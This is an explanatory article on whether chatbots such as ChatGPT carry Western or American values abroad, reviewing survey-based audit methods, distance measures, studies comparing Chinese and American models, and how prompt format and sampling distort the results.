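# Do AI assistants spread one country's values abroad? How to measure it

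## What the claim says and what would have to be true

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots that answer questions in dozens of languages. American companies make all three, and people in many other countries ask them about work, religion, politics and family. Some researchers and commentators argue that the answers reflect American, or more broadly Western, values, and that the assistants therefore spread those values abroad. This argument concerns software, people and states, so no single kind of study can test it.

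Barkin (2026), in *AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias*, describes a friend in Indonesia who asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, how to handle a difficult family dispute. ChatGPT replied in faultless Indonesian. According to the version of the article in Asia Times, it advised the friend to put personal preferences first, speak directly, and consider cutting off relatives who would not respect boundaries. The friend sensed a mismatch, as did Barkin, an anthropologist who has studied Indonesia for more than thirty years and who thought the advice gave too little weight to consensus and family harmony. Barkin gives no transcript or model version, so nobody can rerun the exchange, and a single answer is weak evidence of what an assistant usually says. The example is still a useful illustration because many Americans would find the advice unremarkable, and nothing in the Indonesian text marked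 it as foreign.

People who accept the claim disagree about whether to welcome it. The economist Tyler Cowen, in a column excerpted in April 2025 in Marginal Revolution's *Will American soft power triumph through AI?*, called the Western character of the leading models "one of the biggest soft power victories in all of world history". Barkin told the University of Puget Sound that this is, "intentional or not", a "new vector for the colonization of the mind". They also disagree about how Western Chinese models are. Cowen holds that the Chinese model DeepSeek has an American outlook on nearly everything except Chinese politics, while Barkin counts DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen as real alternatives with a Chinese outlook. They made these claims a year apart and neither names a model version, so they may be describing different ones.

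### How an assistant comes by its values

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer has a model predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. To predict the reply to a letter in an advice column, the model has to learn what columnists tend to recommend. If most of the advice in the collection is American, the advice the model predicts will tend to be American too. Barkin reports that English made up about 89.7% of the training text of Meta's Llama 2, and that only about 5% of Llama 3's was in other languages. Both models are old, and Barkin notes that the makers of the big commercial assistants publish no equivalent figures. The language of a text is also only a rough guide to its values, because Indians, Nigerians and Singaporeans write a great deal of English.

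After pretraining, a model can continue a text in almost any voice, such as a village elder's or a therapist's. The later stages, called post-training, turn it into an assistant with one usual voice. Developers give the model example answers to imitate. They also collect a preference dataset, in which people choose the better of two answers. Developers often then train a second model to predict those choices, and adjust the assistant towards answers that the second model scores highly. Some also write rules about honesty, tone or contested topics, and use them to produce or grade further training answers.

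All this produces the assistant persona, which is the character, tone and values the chatbot shows when nobody has told it to play a role. Its default answer is what it says when neither the user nor the operator (the business that deploys it) has specified a country, culture or viewpoint. Judging by the article, Barkin's friend got a default answer, although using Indonesian hinted at the country.

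Advice to set boundaries could have entered at any of these stages. American advice forums may have supplied it in pretraining, raters may have preferred replies that took the user's side, or a rule about respecting personal autonomy may have encouraged it. If the forum text is responsible, the model should already favor this advice before post-training, whereas if the raters are responsible, the tendency should appear or grow afterwards.

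### One adviser with millions of clients

Someone who types the same family question into a search engine gets a list of results, each under its publisher's name. One might come from an Indonesian magazine, another from an Islamic organisation and a third from an American clinic. The reader can choose among them and discount any that seem foreign. An assistant typically blends material from many origins into one reply, in the user's language and about the user's own case.

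Barkin thinks the missing label matters a great deal, and draws on the anthropologist Brian Larkin's work in Kano, in northern Nigeria, where Muslim viewers reinterpreted Bollywood films in line with local Islamic values. Barkin thinks audiences can do this only when they know that what they are watching is foreign.

Scale is a separate concern. The quirks of a million human advisers partly cancel out, because one aunt urges patience where another urges a clean break, but a lean in one widely used model tends to push answers in the same direction across all its conversations. Answers to the same question still vary with wording and chance, so a tester has to sample many of them to detect the lean.

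Assistants differ from search engines in degree. Search engines have always ranked results, and many now put an AI-written summary above the links. Assistants can search the web and cite what they find. Users can also ask for a different viewpoint, though this helps only those who think to do it. One way is cultural prompting, which means telling the model to answer as, or for, a person from a named country.

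### The human yardsticks

To call an answer "American", a tester needs to know what both Americans and people elsewhere think. Cultural alignment is how closely a model's answers match those of a stated population. Cultural bias means that the answers are systematically closer to those of some populations than others, but it does not imply that they are wrong.

The **World Values Survey (WVS)** is the usual benchmark. It has more than forty years of data from over 120 countries, and its eighth wave runs from 2024 to 2026 (World Values Survey, 2025). For the previous wave, the joint dataset with its European sister survey covers more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries or regions between 2017 and 2022 (European Values Study, *New dataset versions*).

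In the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, respondents rated their agreement with a statement that bears directly on the Indonesian example, "One of my main goals in life has been to make my parents proud." The International Household Survey Network (IHSN) publishes the raw counts in its catalogue of survey data. In IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023) entry for Indonesia, 70.2% of 3,200 respondents agreed strongly in 2018. In its *World Values Survey* (2024) entry for the United States, 29.7% of 2,596 did so in 2017. These figures are unweighted, so they describe the people interviewed and are not national estimates. Adding those who simply agreed raises the shares to about 99% and 80%, so a tester who reduces the scale to agree or disagree shrinks the gap between the two countries from about 40 points to about 19.

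Many people also differ from the average. A surveyor for World Values Survey Indonesia recalled a young adult in Banjarmasin whose views were far more Western and individualistic than expected. Another surveyor noticed that some respondents gave "safe answers", so the benchmark has errors too.

**The Inglehart–Welzel map** condenses such surveys into two axes. As the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) explains, the vertical axis, from traditional to secular-rational values, reflects the importance of religious doctrine. The horizontal axis, from survival to self-expression values, reflects how far people plan their lives independently of obligations to kin. Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, set out the arithmetic. It starts from ten indicators: happiness, trust in others, respect for authority, petition signing, the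 importance of God, views on homosexuality, views on abortion, national pride, post-materialism (roughly, ranking free expression above order and economic security) and an index of autonomy. A factor analysis reduces each person's answers to two scores, PC1 and PC2, and a rescaling turns them into map coordinates:

x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 (survival to self-expression)

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01 (traditional to secular-rational)

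A country's position is the weighted average of its respondents' positions. Greco and colleagues calculate that the two scores account for 39% of the variation between individuals. Inglehart and Welzel report more than 70% for variation between countries, so the map describes countries much better than individuals. None of the ten indicators covers how to treat a difficult relative. A model's place on the map is therefore at best indirect evidence about its family advice.

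The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede and colleagues also compare countries, scoring national cultures on six dimensions, known as **Hofstede's dimensions**: power distance (acceptance of unequal power), uncertainty avoidance, individualism versus collectivism, masculinity versus femininity, long-term versus short-term orientation, and indulgence versus restraint. Individualism versus collectivism matters most here. It measures how much weight a culture gives to personal choice relative to duties to family and group. Hofstede warns against reading national scores as descriptions of individuals.

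The psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified **ten basic values** that individuals hold and arranged them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Studies in 82 countries found that most societies rank the ten in a similar order on average. A model can therefore match almost every country fairly well, so the useful measure is how much better it matches one country than another.

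**The Moral Foundations Questionnaire** measures what people treat as morally relevant. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, by Atari, Haidt and colleagues, presents the questionnaire's second version, developed with data from 25 populations. It has six statements for each of six concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. They replaced the first version partly because its scores could not be reliably compared across populations. Iranians and Americans, for example, responded differently to the items themselves, so a difference in raw scores did not necessarily reflect a difference in morality. The same worry applies to comparing a language model's scores with a person's.

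**The WEIRD critique**, made by Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) in *The Weirdest People in the World?*, is that behavioural scientists made claims about all humanity from samples of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Audits of AI have borrowed the acronym. It covers many countries, so evidence that an assistant sounds WEIRD is not enough to show that it sounds American.

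### Soft power, propaganda and unplanned spread

*Soft Power* (Nye, 2005) defines "soft power", the phrase Cowen uses, as the ability to attract and persuade. Hard power is the ability to coerce, and it grows out of military or economic might. *Soft Power and the Public Diplomacy Revisited* (Nye, 2019) identifies the resources behind soft power as a country's culture, values and policies. Soft power is still a kind of power, so the state must end up with something it wants.

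Propaganda requires someone who sets out to shape opinion for a purpose, while unplanned cultural spread needs no planner or beneficiary. The Indonesian family advice could be any of the three. If officials in Washington had pressed a developer to promote American family norms, it would be propaganda. If American text and American raters influenced the advice without anyone planning it, and Indonesians took up the habit of setting boundaries, it would be unplanned spread. It would be soft power only if Indonesians also became more willing to support something the United States government wants, such as a defence agreement.

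The missing label that worries Barkin may make the norm easier to absorb, but a user who does not know that the advice is American has no particular reason to think better of America.

### The five links

The full claim is a chain, and each link can fail while the others hold.

| Link | Evidence that tests it | A finding that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The default answers favour one country's norms | Survey items and everyday advice questions, put many times to named model versions and compared with human data from many countries | The answers lie equally close to several countries, or change with trivial rewording |
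| 2. Researchers can identify the cause | The same model before and after post-training; models that differ in one ingredient | The lean persists when text, raters and rules come from elsewhere |
| 3. People in other countries meet those answers | Usage surveys and conversation logs, by country, language and topic | Users there ask mainly about code and homework, or state their own context |
| 4. They change as a result | Randomised experiments with later follow-up; comparisons of societies over time | Users disregard the advice, or the shift fades within weeks |
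| 5. The change benefits a state | Opinion of that state, and its success in getting policies it wants | People adopt the norm and the government gains nothing |

If each link has an 80% chance of holding when the earlier ones do, the whole chain has about a 33% chance. Weaker versions of the claim need fewer links. For instance, Barkin's worry about lost diversity can be justified even if no government gains anything.

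The first link needs a definition that a model's answer could fail to meet. Cowen says that a model will adopt a Buddhist persona on request, but that treating religion as an item on a menu is itself Western. That may be true, but by that standard even a perfect Buddhist answer counts as evidence for the claim. Distance from measured human answers is a cruder standard, but it can produce evidence for or against the claim.

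Unlike the other links, the second is about how a norm got into the model. Users can absorb the norm without anyone knowing the cause, but the cause matters when attributing the influence to a country and choosing a remedy.

Testing the fourth link requires a comparison group, because a country whose values shift after it adopts ChatGPT may have been shifting anyway. In the World Values Survey, populations become more secular and more self-expressive as they grow richer and better educated, and AI assistants supposedly push values in the same direction.

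The third and fourth links also multiply. Researchers usually express a change as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation of the measure. On a scale from 1 to 4, Indonesian and American answers about making parents proud differ by a d of about 1.0, going by the raw counts. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of Indonesian adults take personal questions to an assistant and that their answers shift by a d of 0.1, while nobody else's change. The national average then shifts by a d of 0.02, a fiftieth of the gap between the two countries. A survey would need simple random samples of roughly 39,000 people in each of two waves to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small, and the Indonesian sample in 2018 was 3,200.

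## Giving the model a values survey and comparing it with countries

To test the first link, that an assistant's default answers favour one country's norms, most researchers give the model a questionnaire written for people, turn its replies into numbers and work out which country's respondents answered most similarly. This is inexpensive because the human data already exist, but it involves several small choices, and some of them change which country comes out closest.

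### Running the survey

The first step is to choose the survey questions. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) used the ten behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, which makes its results easy to plot. But one of the ten asks how happy the respondent is and another asks whether they have signed a petition, and it is hard to say what a true answer from a chatbot would be. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) points out that some World Values Survey questions are more about respondents' experience than their values. Questions about what is important or justifiable make more sense for a model.

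Another problem is that a model may have seen the World Values Survey's questions and published results in pretraining, since the survey is decades old. Partly for this reason, *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used the European Social Survey instead.

Tao and colleagues opened their prompt with "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." Instead of giving its default answer, a model could reasonably estimate what people around the world think, and a good estimate would be near the global average. Answers close to Finland's therefore show that the model's picture of the average human is skewed, but not what it would recommend to a user. Wightman and colleagues sent the question with no system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator gives a model), which comes closer to measuring the default answer.

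The language of the prompt also matters, and English is hard to match to one country because so many countries use it. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tests whether models reflect American values instead of local ones by asking them questions in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Danish is useful here because nearly everyone who writes it lives in one country.

The tester then repeats each question. Wightman and colleagues asked each question 20 times and kept the most common answer. On average, about 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers to a question differed from its most common one, compared with about 25% for DeepSeek V4. Repeating the questions does not show whether rewording them would change the scores.

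The tester should also set a rule for handling refusals, preferably before seeing any data. In the Wightman study, Claude Opus 4.7 refused about 21% of the time and Mistral Large under 1%. The team dropped eight questions that at least one model never answered, most of them controversial or about specific institutions. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) reran Tao's procedure on twelve models and could not place two of them on the map. Llama 3.1 8B refused under every prompt to say whether homosexuality or abortion is justifiable, and AceGPT-7B, a model aimed at Arabic speakers, would not answer the question on national pride.

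Every way of handling a refusal has a drawback. Dropping the item removes questions on which countries differ sharply, and dropping the model changes what the study is about. Filling in the midpoint of the scale credits the model with an opinion it didn't give. A careful tester publishes the refusal rate for each item and calculates the result in more than one way.

### Three kinds of distance

To place a model on the Inglehart–Welzel map, the tester converts its ten survey answers into coordinates, using the same calculation as for human respondents. The tester then measures the straight-line distance between the model and a country. Tao and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

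A plot with two axes is easy to picture, but it loses a lot of detail. Two sets of answers that differ on several items can end up at the same point if the differences cancel out.

**Cosine similarity** keeps all the items. It treats each set of answers as an arrow and measures the angle between two arrows: 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions. For answers a and m, the formula is

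cos(a, m) = Σ aᵢmᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ mᵢ²)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three items ask how justifiable divorce, casual sex and corporal punishment are, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Divorce | Casual sex | Corporal punishment | Mean | Answers minus the mean | Cosine with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 7 | 5 | 4 | 5.33 | 1.67, −0.33, −1.33 | 0.93 |
| Country B | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4.67 | −0.67, −1.67, 2.33 | −0.84 |
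| Model | 9 | 7 | 3 | 6.33 | 2.67, 0.67, −3.33 | |

For country A, the numerator is 8.67 and the denominator is 2.16 × 4.32, or about 9.33, so the cosine is 0.93. Subtracting the mean first (centring) makes a big difference. On the raw answers, the cosines are 0.98 and 0.77, because all the ratings are positive and the arrows therefore point roughly the same way. Researchers usually also divide by the standard deviation, but that changes only the length of the arrow.

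The cosine of centred answers is the ordinary correlation coefficient, so it ignores how high or low the answers are overall. A country C that answered 4, 2 and 1, three points stricter than country A on every question, would also have a cosine of 0.93 with the model. But the model's ratings would differ from country C's by 4.0 points on average, nearly as much as from country B's (4.3) and far more than from country A's (1.7).

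Centring the ratings is useful because some people rate everything highly, which can look like a difference in values. But it also removes any general willingness to call things justifiable, which is itself a cultural difference and arguably one of the bigger ones. I would expect a sound study to report the distance between the uncentred ratings alongside the correlation.

 

Both measures so far reduce a country to its average. The third kind compares **whole answer distributions**, meaning the share of people who choose each option. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) sets out the steps: record the probability that the model gives to each option, take the share of each country's respondents who chose it, score the similarity of the two, and average over the questions. The score there is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, for which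 *CultureBank* (2024) gives the formula:

JSD(P, Q) = √(½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M)), where M = ½(P + Q)

P and Q are the two distributions, M is their average, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution predicts another.

The Jensen–Shannon distance ignores the order of the options. If a model always chooses "agree strongly", it is as far from a country where everyone chooses "agree" as from one where everyone chooses "disagree strongly". The Wasserstein distance accounts for order by measuring how many steps the answers would have to move along the scale to match. On a four-point scale, the first country is one step away and the second is three. *Mind the Gap* (2026), on Asian public opinion, uses both measures, along with the Hellinger distance, which ignores order as Jensen–Shannon does.

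However, comparing the spread of a model's answers with a country's is odd, because the model's spread comes from chance in how it picks its words rather than from disagreement between people. Newer models' answers often hardly vary. Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, in *Whose Values Prevail?* (2025), chose the old GPT-3.5 Instruct because models such as GPT-4 tended to give extreme probabilities and refused to answer more often.

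### The first audits

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies*, put 24 questions from Hofstede's survey to the early 2023 version of ChatGPT. They asked about the United States, China, Germany, Japan and Spain, beginning each question with a phrase such as "For an average Chinese". They combined the answers into scores on the six Hofstede dimensions, then calculated the rank correlation between those scores and the human scores.

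The United States had the highest rank correlation, 0.70. China's was −0.77 when the questions were in English and 0.54 when they were in Chinese. Each result rests on only six scores, so the correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The American result had a p-value of 0.12, and the correlation fell to 0.41 with a second English wording. Every prompt named a nationality, so the study tested how well ChatGPT could describe Americans or Chinese people rather than what it says by default.

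In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey, 1,000 times each, and compared its answers on 262 variables with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the furthest away. The team also found that the more culturally distant a country was from the United States, the less closely GPT's answers tracked that country's (r = −0.70, across the 49 nations with data).

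The study also used a task that does not ask about values. When shown three words such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people in WEIRD societies tend to pair hair with beard, which belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, which are used together. GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

Tao and colleagues placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o (May 2024), on a map of 107 countries and territories. All five leaned towards self-expression values. The three nearest countries were Finland, Andorra and the Netherlands for GPT-4o; the Netherlands, Switzerland and Iceland for GPT-4-turbo; Australia, Iceland and New Zealand for GPT-4; and Sweden, Norway and Denmark for GPT-3.5-turbo. The United States was not among the three nearest for any of these four models.

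In their 2026 rerun, Nguyen and Ahmad found the same lean in all ten models they could place. GPT-4o was at (3.66, 0.18), close to the average GPT position of (3.35, 0.50) in the original study. A model's country of origin seemed to matter little. Yi-6B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, was at (3.28, 0.53), about half a unit from GPT-4o, while the American Claude Sonnet 4.6 was at (1.28, 0.39), more than two units away. Individual positions are unreliable, so the direction the models share is safer evidence than any one model's coordinates.

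### Ten Chinese models and ten American ones

If American companies build American values into their models, Chinese companies' models should show different values. Haslett, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (December 2025), using ten models from each country. The American models included Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, and the Chinese ones included DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Ernie 4.5. Most or all of these models now have successors.

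The team used two questionnaires. One was the 36-item second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which 517 Chinese and 515 American participants had answered. The other was a set of 19 World Values Survey items on whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are justifiable, which 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents had answered. The team gave each model both questionnaires in English and in Chinese, under three personas in which it was told that it was Chinese, told that it was American, or told nothing about nationality. They ran each of the six conditions 20 times and averaged the answers.

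They then standardised the ratings within each person and each model, and calculated the cosine similarity between each model's ratings and each participant's. A regression separated the effect of the participant's nationality from that of the model's origin.

The models answered without a persona, and each group of participants was compared with answers in its own language. On the World Values Survey items, the models' cosines with Chinese respondents were 0.30 lower than with American ones. This gap was about 0.32 for American models and about 0.29 for Chinese models, an interaction with model origin of 0.03. On the moral questionnaire the gap was smaller, about 0.18, and the team found no sign that a model's origin affected it.

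Claude Opus 4, GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2 and Ernie 4.5 each refused some World Values Survey items in all 20 runs, which left eight Chinese and seven American models for the 0.30 figure. Models refused less often when assigned a nationality, and the persona analysis excluded only DeepSeek-V2, GPT-4 and Yi-34B.

Language and persona had small effects. On the World Values Survey items, asking in a participant's own language raised the cosine by 0.042, and giving the model the participant's nationality raised it by 0.038. Sharing a country of origin added 0.008. Together, these figures suggest that a Chinese-made model, told that it is Chinese and questioned in Chinese, would still have a cosine about 0.2 higher with Americans than with Chinese people. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) similarly found that a multilingual model's moral judgements varied with the language, but the variation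 did not reproduce the differences between countries.

A few topics account for a good part of the gap. On the moral questionnaire, Americans and the models rated statements about care (avoiding harm to others) much higher than Chinese participants did, and removing those items shrank the gap by about a third. On the World Values Survey, the questions about homosexuality and corporal punishment contributed most, followed by those about casual sex and wrongly claiming government benefits. The models and the Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese respondents were, and less accepting of corporal punishment and wrongly claiming benefits.

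Anyone copying this design should also know that, on the moral questionnaire, Haslett and colleagues found the average Chinese answers slightly more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese participants. This may be because the Chinese participants agreed less with each other, in which case almost any fixed set of answers would match them less well. To see whether this could account for the models' result, the team compared the models' tilt towards Americans with that of the Chinese average. The tilt was substantially larger for every one of the 20 models, so the quirk does not fully account for it.

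Other work does find differences between Chinese and American models. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Western models put autonomy first and Chinese models favour harmony. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), Qwen's responses closely matched China's Hofstede scores on every dimension, while DeepSeek, like the United States, scored low on acceptance of unequal power. The Qwen result fits Barkin's view of that model. The DeepSeek result fits Cowen's description of DeepSeek as American in outlook, but not Barkin's view of it.

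These findings may be compatible with the survey result, because a model can prefer harmony to autonomy and still give American-looking answers about homosexuality and corporal punishment. I think the results seem to conflict because "Chinese values" is too broad to test with one questionnaire.

### American, Western, rich or educated?

A comparison of two countries isn't enough to support the title *Made-in China, Thinking in America*. In the invented example, the model looks like country A when the only other choice is country B. But if we add a country D that answers 8, 6 and 2, its cosine with the model is exactly 1.00, so country A was only the closer of the first two. Similarly, a model that answers just as Swedes do could easily come out closer to Americans than to Chinese people.

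To find out which population a model resembles, a tester needs comparison groups that separate the possible explanations.

| The answers might resemble | What the tester should then find |
|---|---|
| Americans in particular | Americans are closer than Canadians, Britons or Swedes with similar education and income |
| Westerners in general | Several Western countries are about equally close, and equally rich Japan is further away |
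| People in rich countries | Japan is about as close as Western countries with similar incomes |
| Highly educated people | Graduates are closer than non-graduates within each country, including Indonesia |
| Internet users | Heavy users are closer than non-users of similar age and education in the same country |

More than one of these can be true, but the existing evidence is weakest for the first. The map studies put several OpenAI models nearest to northern Europe. Atari and colleagues found the United States among the closest countries, but Uruguay was right beside it. In their data, the match between GPT and a country correlated at 0.85 with both the country's human development index and its (logged) income per person. Both correlations are stronger than the −0.70 for distance from the United States, though the sets of countries may not be identical.

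Qi and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 Instruct with 64 countries and territories on 47 questions, and entered each part of the WEIRD label (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) as a separate predictor of the Wasserstein distance. Only national income and being Western mattered once they controlled for the other predictors. Income had the stronger effect, with a standardised coefficient of −0.47 (negative means closer), compared with −0.32 for being Western. When they told the model which country to answer for, it also represented a group containing major East Asian societies and Russia relatively well. The study covers only one old model, and the separate effects are hard to estimate because rich countries also tend to be educated and industrialised.

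Country-level figures cannot show which people within a country the model resembles. The best evidence on this comes from Wightman and colleagues, who compared ten recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with 50,116 individuals in 29 European countries and Israel. They scored each pair of answers by plain distance on a scale from 0 to 1. People with more education and money were closer to the models, and religious people were further away. Distance from the models differed by 0.039 between those most and least comfortable on their household income, and by about 0.05 between Protestants and Muslims.

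The people who spent the most time online were closer than average to the model's answers, but so were those who spent the least. Atari and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between a country's internet access and how well GPT matched its people. That correlation may therefore have more to do with the kind of country that has good internet access than with the people who use the internet.

Education and income explain little of the difference between countries either. Swedes were the closest to the models and Bulgarians the furthest, with a gap of 0.090, larger than the gap for any single social characteristic. Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples so that every country had roughly the same mix of people, and the spread between countries barely changed. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294.

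The pattern was similar across American, French and Chinese models, which supports the finding that a model's origin makes little difference. But the European Social Survey does not cover the United States, so it cannot show whether the models would have matched Americans more closely than Swedes. A tester who wants to call a model American needs individual-level data that includes Americans.

A model can also be far from the population it most resembles. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents, after converting the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. The largest Wasserstein distance between any two countries was 0.484, and most models were further than that from even their closest country. The models answered questions in 625 invented situations, which varied things like economic hardship and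 social pressure, so these are not purely default answers. Still, Atari and colleagues also found GPT to be an outlier among human populations on some dimensions. Rather than calling many of these models American, it may be more accurate to say that they are unlike any human population but closest to rich Westerners.

### Disagreement within a country

Suppose half of a country's people rate divorce at 1 and the other half at 9. The average is 5, so a model that always answers 5 matches the country perfectly on any measure that compares only averages, even though nobody there gave that answer. A measure that compares whole distributions shows the mismatch, because every person's answer would have to move four points to match the model's.

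Real countries are rarely split so neatly, but people within them still disagree a lot. In the European data, country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in how close individuals were to a model. Adding 15 social characteristics raised the total to 28% to 43%. More than half of the variation was therefore among people who were alike in country, education, income, religion and everything else the researchers measured.

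The share that country explains also depends on the questions. For most of the models, country explained much less on the 21 items that measure Schwartz's basic values than on the full set, which included practical and political topics. Social scientists disagree about how much country matters to values. According to Wightman and colleagues, some argue that values vary far more within countries than between them, while others maintain that nations are powerful cultural units.

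Averaging over people who disagree can also give a high score to a model that answers near the middle of the scale, because a middle answer is never very far from anyone's. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score of the ten models, at 0.745, and was one of two that tended to answer this way. A tester should calculate what a model that always chose the midpoint would score before treating a high score as cultural alignment.

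Reporting how many people in a country already hold views close to the model's answers would help in judging its influence abroad. If a fifth of Indonesians agree with those answers more than the typical American does, the assistant is supporting one side of an existing disagreement in Indonesia rather than introducing new views. A comparison of national averages would not show this.

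## Checking whether survey scores are signal or noise

In audits so far, most models' answers are closest to those of people in rich Western countries. That result means little if the same model answers differently when the tester changes something that should not matter. People's answers also shift a little when a survey reorders the options or adds a "don't know" box, but a language model's answers can shift by as much as answers differ between countries.

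### What moves an answer

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible token and then using those probabilities to draw one at random. The seed is the number that starts the random draw, so a new seed can produce a different answer to the same question. The temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, which makes its answers repeatable, but a model that gives "agree" a 55% chance then looks as certain as one that gives it 99%.

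Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, shows how much results can depend on whether a model's answers are sampled or always use the most probable token. The study put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models and calculated the mean squared difference between their answers and national averages, on scales from 0 to 1. Americans and Britons differ by 0.009 on this measure, and Germans and Iranians by 0.069, the most of any pair. When Mistral 7B was told to reason before answering, its difference from the Americans was 0.022 with sampled answers, about the same as between two Western countries, but 0.188 when it always took the most probable token. Libovický needed about 100 samples per question for a stable average, while earlier studies typically drew between one and ten.

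Changing the prompt can change a model's answer even without random sampling. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families (versions not given) at temperature zero and altered the prompts in seven ways. They measured the share of altered prompts that produced a model's most common answer, so a score of 1 means the answer never changed.

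| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout and spacing | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels (such as 1, 2, 3 for A, B, C) | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

The consistency figures for shuffled options may be too low. Kamal and colleagues describe converting new labels back to the original options, but for shuffled options they mention tracking only the correct answer, which a survey question does not have. If they compared the letters a model chose rather than the answers those letters stood for, a model that chose "agree" every time would look inconsistent, because shuffling changes the letter for "agree".

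Other studies do find large order effects. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) put 62 World Values Survey questions to nine models, and all nine favoured whichever option came last. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when it came last as when it came first. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the scale moved the average answers of models built on the small Phi-3-mini by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is roughly the gap between Indonesians and Americans on making their parents proud. To correct for this, the study reversed the scale for half of the samples and converted those answers back.

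The number of answer options also matters. In the study by Rupprecht and colleagues, most models reproduced their original answers less often on 10-point scales than on 4-point ones. Given eleven options, every model except the smallest chose the middle one most often. The larger models were more consistent overall. For many of the changes tested, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave exactly the same spread of answers in more than half of cases, compared with under 5% for Llama 3.2 1B.

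The effect of wording also depends on the kind of question. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tested five wordings of a questionnaire on Schwartz's values and five of a task that asks for decisions in concrete situations. Across wordings, the questionnaire results varied by 9.3% of their average and the decision results by 2.5%, which is one reason to test a model's advice as well as its survey answers.

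### Format changes compared with national differences

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind survey audits. Stability means that a model's apparent values persist when the format changes. Extrapolability means that closeness to a country on a few topics predicts closeness on others. Steerability means that cultural prompting works. The models tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2411, which their makers have since replaced.

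To test stability, they used 180 questions with human answers from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the options and asked for either an option's number or its full text. Their benchmark was the standard deviation of the differences between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The format changes often moved a model's answers by more than that. A single benchmark for 180 questions is rough, because a format effect of 0.15 would exceed the differences on a question where countries nearly agree, but not on one where they are 0.5 apart.

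Khan and colleagues also built a hiring task that does not mention values. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs into pairs with opposing tones, such as individualist and collectivist, producing 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The models then indicated which letter they preferred. The researchers varied whether the models compared the letters or rated each one separately, whether they gave reasons, how many points the scale had, and whether the prompt cast them as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

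Asking for reasons had the largest effect, 0.770 on the preference between long-term and short-term orientation. Changing the role had an effect of 0.367 on the same dimension, while the effect of the number of points on the scale never exceeded 0.088. But the change of role was less trivial than it sounds, because the hiring manager in the prompt works for "an organization focused on improvement and progress", which is a reason to favour a forward-looking letter.

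The effect sizes for two-way comparisons can mislead because the formula multiplies each condition's average by its share of the answers before subtracting. Two conditions with the same average but different numbers of answers would therefore appear to differ. This may be why, when the models had to give reasons, an effect of 0.298 on one dimension was not statistically significant but a smaller one of 0.283 on another was. The significance tests keep the group sizes fixed, so they are a better guide.

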